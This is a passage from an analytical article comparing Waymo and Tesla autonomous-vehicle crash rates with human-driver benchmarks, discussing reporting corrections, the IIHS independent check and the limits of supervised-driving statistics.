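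Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Waymo's rate counts crashes per mile for each of its own cars, so the human rate must also count each crashed vehicle. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven by people in 2022. The human rate of 2.1 that Chen and colleagues use counts crashes.

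Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. Waymo has to report even minor contacts to the federal government, and in 41 percent of its reported single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers don't report about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of those with injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77 and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

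#### Critics and an independent check

Waymo analyses its own record, but it publishes the mileage and the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the results are also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results therefore don't apply to country roads or to snow, which is rare in all of Waymo's cities. The adjustment for location also doesn't account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

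Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The benchmark is right for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not for judging whether they are better than a careful driver. If attentive, sober drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64 percent lower than theirs. Waymo hasn't published a crash rate for that group because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

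The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, the researchers removed duplicates and cases that weren't real crashes, and kept 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. A crash with a deployed airbag qualified, for example, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

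Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's 68 percent lower. The comparison depends on the researchers' judgement about what people report, but if twice as many of Waymo's crashes had been counted, its rate would still have been 37 percent below the human one.

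Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had driven little there. IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall, almost the same as the 82 percent in Waymo's own analysis, which used different methods and covered a different period.

#### Do disengagements follow the same trend?

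Waymo's reported disengagement rate has risen while its driverless cars' crash rate has fallen. Its Californian test cars drove almost 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and 19,234 in 2025. Its driverless cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in their first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and about 46 in the next 200 million, or 0.23 per million.

Interventions and crashes may still be related, since the remaining test driving may have become harder and the mix of cities also changed. But Chen and colleagues' method would have predicted a higher crash rate in 2025 than in 2020, while the driverless service was becoming safer by this measure.

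The two sets of figures can also seem to confirm the old ratio by coincidence. Dividing 3.4 million driverless miles per airbag crash by 19,234 test miles per disengagement gives about 180 disengagements per crash, close to the 178 from ten years earlier. The ratio would be 78 for injury crashes and 41 for the crashes that IIHS counted, so an analyst could get very different ratios by choosing which crashes to count.

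The driverless record allows a rough check of replay. For Waymo's supervised miles in 2019, the two real airbag crashes and five simulated ones give a combined rate of 1.15 per million miles, close to the human benchmark of 1.32 for Phoenix. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 per million miles. Replay may have overestimated crashes, but seven years of software improvements could also explain the difference, and the earlier rate is uncertain because it is based on only seven crashes.

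### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record, and the public knows less about it. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the federal government, according to the news site Electrek. Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 miles per crash. With only 14 crashes, the true average could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash, even if the estimated mileage is correct.

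Comparing this with the human rate of police-reported crashes would be unfair to Tesla, because the federal reports include minor crashes. If 22 percent of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, there were about three, or 3.8 per million miles, which is close to the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. But the government raised its reporting threshold for property damage in 2025, so a larger share of Tesla's crashes may have been that serious. If half were, the rate would be 8.8 per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

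Written descriptions of the crashes would help settle this, but Tesla had them redacted as confidential business information. IIHS researchers used such details to sort other companies' crashes. Without the descriptions, outsiders have little evidence of what happened beyond the form's standard entries, such as the injury category.

These crashes also happened with a monitor on board who could intervene but had no steering wheel, so the rate doesn't measure how often the cars would crash driving alone or with an ordinary safety driver.

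Crash reports can also provide the number of crashes for cars without a monitor, but companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage. Tesla's mileage has to come from its announcements, such as its July 2026 claim of 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents".

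A car could drive 380,000 miles without an injury crash and still be no safer than an average human driver. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate they would have about 1.2 in 380,000 miles, and the chance of having none would be 29 percent. At the rate of Waymo's own cars in Austin, the chance would be 82 percent. Over a million miles, the chance of none at the human rate would be only 4 percent, so a clean record would be meaningful evidence if it covered every injury crash, regardless of fault.

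### What a supervised crash rate measures

Tesla makes a much larger claim for cars with a driver. In November 2025 it reported that North American owners using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. A major collision is roughly one in which an airbag deploys. By these figures, people using the software have about one seventh as many major collisions per mile.

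Even if the figures are accurate, they measure the software and the owner together. In Waymo's 2019 tests, cars supervised by safety drivers had two crashes in which an airbag deployed, and simulated replays predicted seven such crashes without the drivers.

The same supervised record could come from software with very different crash rates on its own, depending on how many collisions the owners prevent. If they prevent half of the major collisions that the software would otherwise cause, it would have one every 2.5 million miles without them. If they prevent 99 percent, it would have one every 50,000 miles. Owners' intervention counts can't show which rate is closer to the truth without evidence of which takeovers were necessary.

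The comparison with the average driver has problems too. Owners may use the software more on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and drive by hand in places they find difficult. Teslas are also newer than the average American car and have modern safety features such as automatic braking. A fairer test would compare similar Teslas on the same roads with the software on and off.

Such a test would show whether an owner is safer with the software than without it. The owner could be safer even if the software were unfit to drive alone, because the owner and the software can correct each other's mistakes. The result could change if owners pay less attention as the software improves.
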